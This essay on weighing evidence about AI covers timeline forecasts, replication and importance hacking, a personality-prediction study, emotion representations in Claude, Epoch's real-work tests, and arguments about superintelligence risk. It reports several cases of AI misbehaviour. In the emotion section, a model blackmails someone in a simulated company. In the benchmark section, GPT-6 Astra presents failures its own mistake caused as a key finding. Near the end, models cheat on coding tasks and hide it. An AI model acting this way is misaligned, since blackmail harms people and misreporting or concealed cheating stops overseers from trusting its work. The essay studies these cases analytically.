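Even ten forecasts provide some evidence about calibration. If the forecasts are independent, getting exactly six right is about 22 times likelier for someone with a true success rate of 60% than for someone with a rate of 90%, so a person who said 90% each time has reason to suspect overconfidence. It is much less clear that practice on trivia makes people calibrated about AI, where the answers may take decades to arrive.

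### Timelines

Greenberg thinks that even someone who expects superhuman AI to take a century can hardly rule out its arrival in the next 10 or 20 years, and the arithmetic mostly supports him. Suppose the chance of arrival is the same every year and there is a 50% chance of arrival within 100 years. The yearly chance is then about 0.7%, which adds up to 7% within 10 years and 13% within 20.

The 20-year estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the yearly chance is constant. If researchers need several breakthroughs first, the yearly chance might start near zero and rise steadily. The same 100-year median then gives only about 3% within 20 years. If today's spending on AI is unusually high and won't last, the chance could be concentrated in the near future, and the 20-year figure would be above 13%. Nobody knows which of these is right, so we can't be sure that superhuman AI is far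 off.

Greenberg also asked about the common view that progress will flatten out, following an S-shaped curve instead of an exponential one. The two curves look much the same early on, so progress so far is poor evidence for either. Because both theories predict it, it gives little support to people who are confident that rapid progress will continue. Soares replied that people who said a decade ago that AI was 100 years away now say it is at least 10 years away, and are just as relaxed. That is a fair criticism of them, but it covers only forecasts that were too slow. Bourgon gave an example of the opposite mistake. The researchers who founded the field at Dartmouth thought a few graduate students could make a lot of progress in a summer, and 70 years later the field was still struggling.

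Greenberg was surprised that an AI could be as general as ChatGPT and still fail at basic tasks. That result counts against the belief that made it surprising, which was that abilities arrive together. Soares was surprised too, and said that every time AI solves a problem, people learn that the problem was easier than they had thought, as happened with chess. So broad ability came sooner than Greenberg expected, but it was also a weaker sign that everything else was close. This is a better reason to widen the range of predicted dates than to move it earlier.

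Recent forecasts from inside the field put artificial general intelligence (AGI) far less than a century away. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities, in two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg has put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Legg uses the term for an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do.

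The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts a narrower development in its 2026 "Q2" update, an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. For one of the group's forecasters, its model put the chance of this at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought that was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

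None of these milestones is superintelligence, so a person could accept all three forecasts and still expect superintelligence to take much longer. But they would need to explain why, since AI that can do most programming might speed up later research.

The AI Futures Project made forecasts using three methods, based on the length of coding tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made the group slightly more confident. Only a slight increase is justified, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have unknowingly leaned towards their existing views.

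Nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of superintelligence, because it can arrive for the first time only once, but forecasters can still be right or wrong about the steps on the way. The AI Futures Project graded its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. It also found a clear miss, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario expected. Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did, so a good record in one field evidently doesn't guarantee one in another. But these results aren't independent, because once AI had advanced quickly, everyone who expected slow progress was wrong on many questions at once.

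There will never be a track record for human extinction. Bourgon told Greenberg that on some days he would put the chance of AI going very badly at 75% or more, and on more optimistic days at perhaps 25%. The odds go from 3:1 to 1:3, a ninefold change with no new evidence, so neither number means much by itself. His conclusion doesn't depend on which is right, because he thinks even 25% is far too high, as it would be for a plane crash. Greenberg's defence of rough numbers works well when the whole range leads to the same decision, as it does here. It helps less when an estimate runs from 0.1% to 10%, since those two numbers could reasonably lead to very different policies.

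## Checking whether a study supports a claim about AI

A Bayes factor is only useful if it describes what a study actually found. Someone who reads that AI understands personality better than psychologists may change their mind a lot, although the researchers tested a much narrower skill. Six questions help to catch this:

1. What did the researchers measure?
2. What did they compare it with?
3. How many cases did they test?
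4. Did they choose their analysis in advance?
5. Does the result replicate, meaning that it holds when someone repeats the study with new data?
6. Does the headline go further than the result?

The fourth question matters because researchers who try several analyses and report the best one can get a striking result by chance. This is one form of p-hacking. Preregistration guards against it by having researchers file their plan before they collect data.

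### Importance hacking

Greenberg (2022), in *Importance Hacking*, named a different problem. A p-hacked result tends to disappear when someone repeats the study. An importance-hacked result comes back, but it is less valuable than the write-up led reviewers to think. He described four ways this happens:

- Researchers show one thing and claim a more important one that sounds similar, such as testing an idea in a simple video game and claiming it holds in real life.
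- They make a familiar finding look new, perhaps by renaming it.
- They present a result as useful when the effect is too small to matter.
- They tell a tidy story and play down the results that spoil it.

Greenberg's original definition of importance hacking covered only results that didn't deserve publication. Transparent Replications, the Clearer Thinking project that repeats psychology studies, now uses the term for any real finding that a paper makes look more valuable than it is. The project says this probably often happens by accident. The wider meaning suits claims about AI better, since many of them first appear in company announcements that no journal reviews.

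Transparent Replications gives papers up to five stars on each of three criteria. Transparency covers whether the materials, data and code are public, and whether the researchers followed any preregistered plan. Replicability is the share of the main findings that replicate, so a paper with four out of five earns four stars. A finding normally counts as replicated only if the new result points the same way and is statistically significant, according to the project's *Explaining our Replicability Ratings*. Clarity is how likely a reader is to get an accurate impression. It is the most subjective of the three, but a paper can lose stars on it for making a false claim based on a result that replicates.

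*Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* reports early results from Transparent Replications. Of the 12 studies the team repeated, 10 held up completely or mostly, while psychologists had predicted that only 55% of recent studies would. The team found no clear p-hacking but found at least minor importance hacking in seven of the first 12 papers. One paper, on social variety and well-being, got five stars for replicability and one for clarity. The team notes that 12 is a small number of studies.

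Seven of the dozen papers were preregistered, but five of those had unacknowledged changes from their plans. Readers should therefore compare a paper with its plan before trusting the word "preregistered".

Transparent Replications chooses recent papers on human psychology and behaviour, according to its page *Our Replication Process*. The reports it lists cover subjects such as belief in election fraud, false memories and court attendance, and none is about AI. A judgement of AI research based on the project's standards is therefore an application of them, not the project's own verdict.

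### Can AI understand personality?

*Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2024) compares how well AI systems, academics and lay people predict the correlation between two personality statements. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things go together. If people who agree with "I am an extraordinary person" tend to disagree with "I am easily discouraged", the correlation is negative.

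The researchers used 249 pairs of statements. A third had clearly negative correlations, a third had correlations near zero, and a third had clearly positive correlations. They recruited 254 lay people and 272 academics in psychology and behavioural science, 44% of whom were graduate students. Each person saw 30 random pairs. Two general language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, judged every pair three times.

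The fifth competitor was PersonalityMap, a system from Greenberg's company Spark Wave. Its developers had trained it specifically for this task on nearly a million pairs, leaving out all the statements in the test.

| | Average error of individual predictors | Correlation of median predictions with the truth | Median predictions in the right range, out of 249 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 0.29 | 0.88 | 196 |
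| Academics | 0.20 | 0.90 | 193 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.78 | 183 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 0.80 | 184 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 0.91 | 203 |

The first column compares the AI systems with individual academics. GPT-4o had a lower average error than 70% of the academics, Claude had a lower error than 95% of them, and PersonalityMap had a lower error than all of them.

The other two columns use each group's median, or middle, prediction for each pair. Against these medians, the general models no longer do better. The academics' medians had significantly smaller errors than GPT-4o's predictions, and their errors did not differ significantly from Claude's. They also tracked the true correlations better than either model did.

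The ranking changes because people's mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 and three people guess 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. A model's estimate of 0.4 is closer than two of the three guesses, but their median is exactly right. Running one model three times helps much less, because it makes nearly the same mistakes each time. The academics' individual predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the truth, compared with 0.80 for Claude's predictions and 0.90 for the academics' medians.

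Both rankings are correct. The individual results are relevant to someone choosing between one psychologist and Claude, and the medians to someone who can survey a whole group. The comparison of medians somewhat favours people, because it pools at least 16 human opinions on each pair but only three runs of a single model. Comparing people with a panel of several different models would be fairer.

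Individual lay people made large errors, but their median estimates tracked the true correlations very well. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that lay people have good instincts about which statements go together but a poor sense of how strong such correlations usually are. Someone who doubles every correlation, for example, makes large errors but still gets the order of the pairs exactly right.

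The study does well on advance planning, since the researchers preregistered it and disclosed that they had later reworded one hypothesis. It does less well on the last check. According to the abstract, academics and PersonalityMap outperform language models and lay people, on medians, "on most measures". The three measures were the size of the error, the correlation with the truth, and whether a prediction fell in the right range (negative, near zero or positive). The groups did not differ significantly on the third. Academics clearly beat lay people only on error, and they clearly beat Claude only on correlation.

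The discussion also describes PersonalityMap as "outperforming even aggregate expert estimates". Its scores were slightly better than the academics', but the difference wasn't significant on any of the three measures. The wording matters more than usual because Greenberg and another author created PersonalityMap, as the paper discloses. Preregistration and the unseen test statements help to keep that conflict of interest from affecting the numbers, but they can't keep it from affecting how the paper describes them.

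"Understand" in the title is also too strong a word for this skill. The study is weak evidence that AI could manipulate people, because knowing how answers correlate across thousands of people is very different from knowing what would persuade one of them.

Both general models are also versions from the first half of 2024, so the study can't show that a specialised system still beats the best general ones. The researchers published their survey and prompt, so anyone could repeat the test with current models. That would check the human results and show how newer models compare.

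### Emotions inside a language model

In the May 2026 interview on Clearer Thinking, Greenberg described "a recent paper" about whether AI systems model emotions internally. He didn't name it, but his description closely matches research by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) reports that they found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, meaning patterns of activity inside the model that each correspond to a concept such as anger. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that similar emotions have similar patterns, and that the patterns differ mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotion is.

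Greenberg correctly reported the main findings, that the activity for anger rises when the model reads about someone getting angry and that researchers can change the model's behaviour by intervening on that activity. His words "sections" and "regions" are a little misleading because they suggest that each emotion has its own part of the model. Each emotion's pattern is a direction, a combination of many internal values, and the same values can contribute to several emotions.

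He also said that the model gets this understanding "kind of for free" by learning to predict text. That is plausible, since keeping track of a character's anger makes it easier to continue a story about them. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also been through later training as an assistant, so changing its behaviour doesn't show which stage produced the patterns. Bourgon interpreted the patterns more carefully, and spoke of "emotion, or something that we can map to emotion".

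One experiment placed the model in a simulated company where it had a chance to blackmail someone, and it did so 22% of the time. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate" and weakened the one for "calm", the rate rose to 72%. When they did the opposite, it fell to 0%.

Changing a pattern inside a model and seeing whether its behaviour changes gives much stronger evidence than a correlation. A pattern that is active whenever the model reads about desperate people might have no effect on what the model does. It could simply respond to words like "deadline" while something else drives the behaviour. If researchers change only that pattern, any reliable difference in behaviour comes from the change. In his essay on importance hacking, Greenberg warns about researchers who find that two things go together and claim that one causes the other.

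Blackmail became more common when the researchers pushed the model one way and disappeared when they pushed it the other way, which is hard to explain if interfering with the model just disrupted it. It is less clear how much each emotion contributed, because the researchers changed two patterns at once.

Neither kind of evidence shows that Claude feels anything. A novelist can work out what a desperate character would do without being desperate, and a model with no experiences could use these patterns in the same way. Sofroniew and colleagues called what they found "functional emotions" and didn't claim that Claude has feelings. A headline that drops the word "functional" makes their finding about behaviour sound like a claim that Claude feels emotions.

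### Benchmarks and real work

People often judge AI by benchmarks, standard tests that make models easy to compare. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has also tested models on the work its own staff do.

In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and research on data centres. They got about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the work against the standards it sets for its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), although Astra was three points ahead on the index.

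Someone who knew only the index scores would have expected Astra to do slightly better. Topping the index also didn't mean that a model could do the job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer versions of both, and found that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead the index.

A single score can hide a model's strengths and weaknesses. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when Astra first topped the index, it set a record in maths but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Benchmarks also tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, while much of Epoch's work takes judgement. In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key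 finding about the models, though its own mistake had caused them.

The tie at 65% is weak evidence that the two models are equally useful. If all 11 tasks counted equally, one task going from complete failure to full marks would move a model's average by about nine points. With only one attempt at each task, luck could easily have hidden a small lead for either model. The evidence that neither met the standard is stronger, because both were 35 points short of full marks.

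A score of 65% also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to replacing Epoch's staff. Hong and colleagues say that the AI's work on all of those tasks would be rejected or sent back for revision. But a draft that needs correcting can still save time, so the test is a better measure of whether AI can replace a worker than of whether it can help one. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try, so the average leaves out some work that AI can already do.

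Benchmarks can still be informative when the differences are large. The models with downloadable weights lag months behind on Epoch's cybersecurity index, and they struggled even with Epoch's well-defined tasks.

### When there is nothing to test

Researchers can repeat all three studies, but they can't run them on a superintelligence because none exists. Greenberg raised this problem in the October 2025 interview on Clearer Thinking, relaying the complaint that climate scientists have data and models while people worried about AI have only theory.

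Soares replied that "reality is not always fair in the problems it hands people". He illustrated this with a would-be dictator whose good behaviour during a week in charge of a village proves very little. Soares imagined someone mocking the people who doubt this candidate for holding an unfalsifiable theory, and asking what he could do in the village to satisfy them. Soares thinks the mockery would be unfair, because the doubters didn't choose to face a problem that is so hard to test.

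This explains well why there is no easy, decisive test, but it doesn't make up for the missing data. If the week in the village reveals little, people are left with what they already believed, and that belief needs support too. History offers plenty of support in the case of dictators, because many people have held unchecked power, but there is no such record for superintelligence. The analogy therefore makes the worry look better supported than it is.

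The village example also makes testing look more hopeless than it is. If one tyrant in ten revealed himself during the week, a clean record would be slight evidence in the candidate's favour, and a clean record in longer, more tempting trials would be stronger evidence. Researchers can also look inside an AI and change what they find, as the emotion study shows, which nobody can do with a politician. But they still see far too little to identify everything a model is pursuing.

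Climate scientists can't experiment on the Earth of 2100 either. They rely on well-tested physics, records of past climates, and predictions they can compare with later measurements. Soares said that evidence about AI is mounting too, and pointed to models that cheat on programming tasks and hide it, but he conceded that he had no comparable statistics. Such cases show that today's models do things nobody wanted. His forecast also depends on how this behaviour changes as models become more capable. Researchers can measure that from one generation to the next, but applying the results to a system far beyond human ability would still require a large extrapolation.

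Soares also argued that the burden of proof should fall on the people racing to build smarter machines. That is a reasonable rule, and regulators apply a similar one to new medicines, but rejecting an untested medicine doesn't show that it is poisonous. Similarly, the lack of data about superintelligence can justify holding back without supporting Soares's confidence that building it soon would be "a death sentence".
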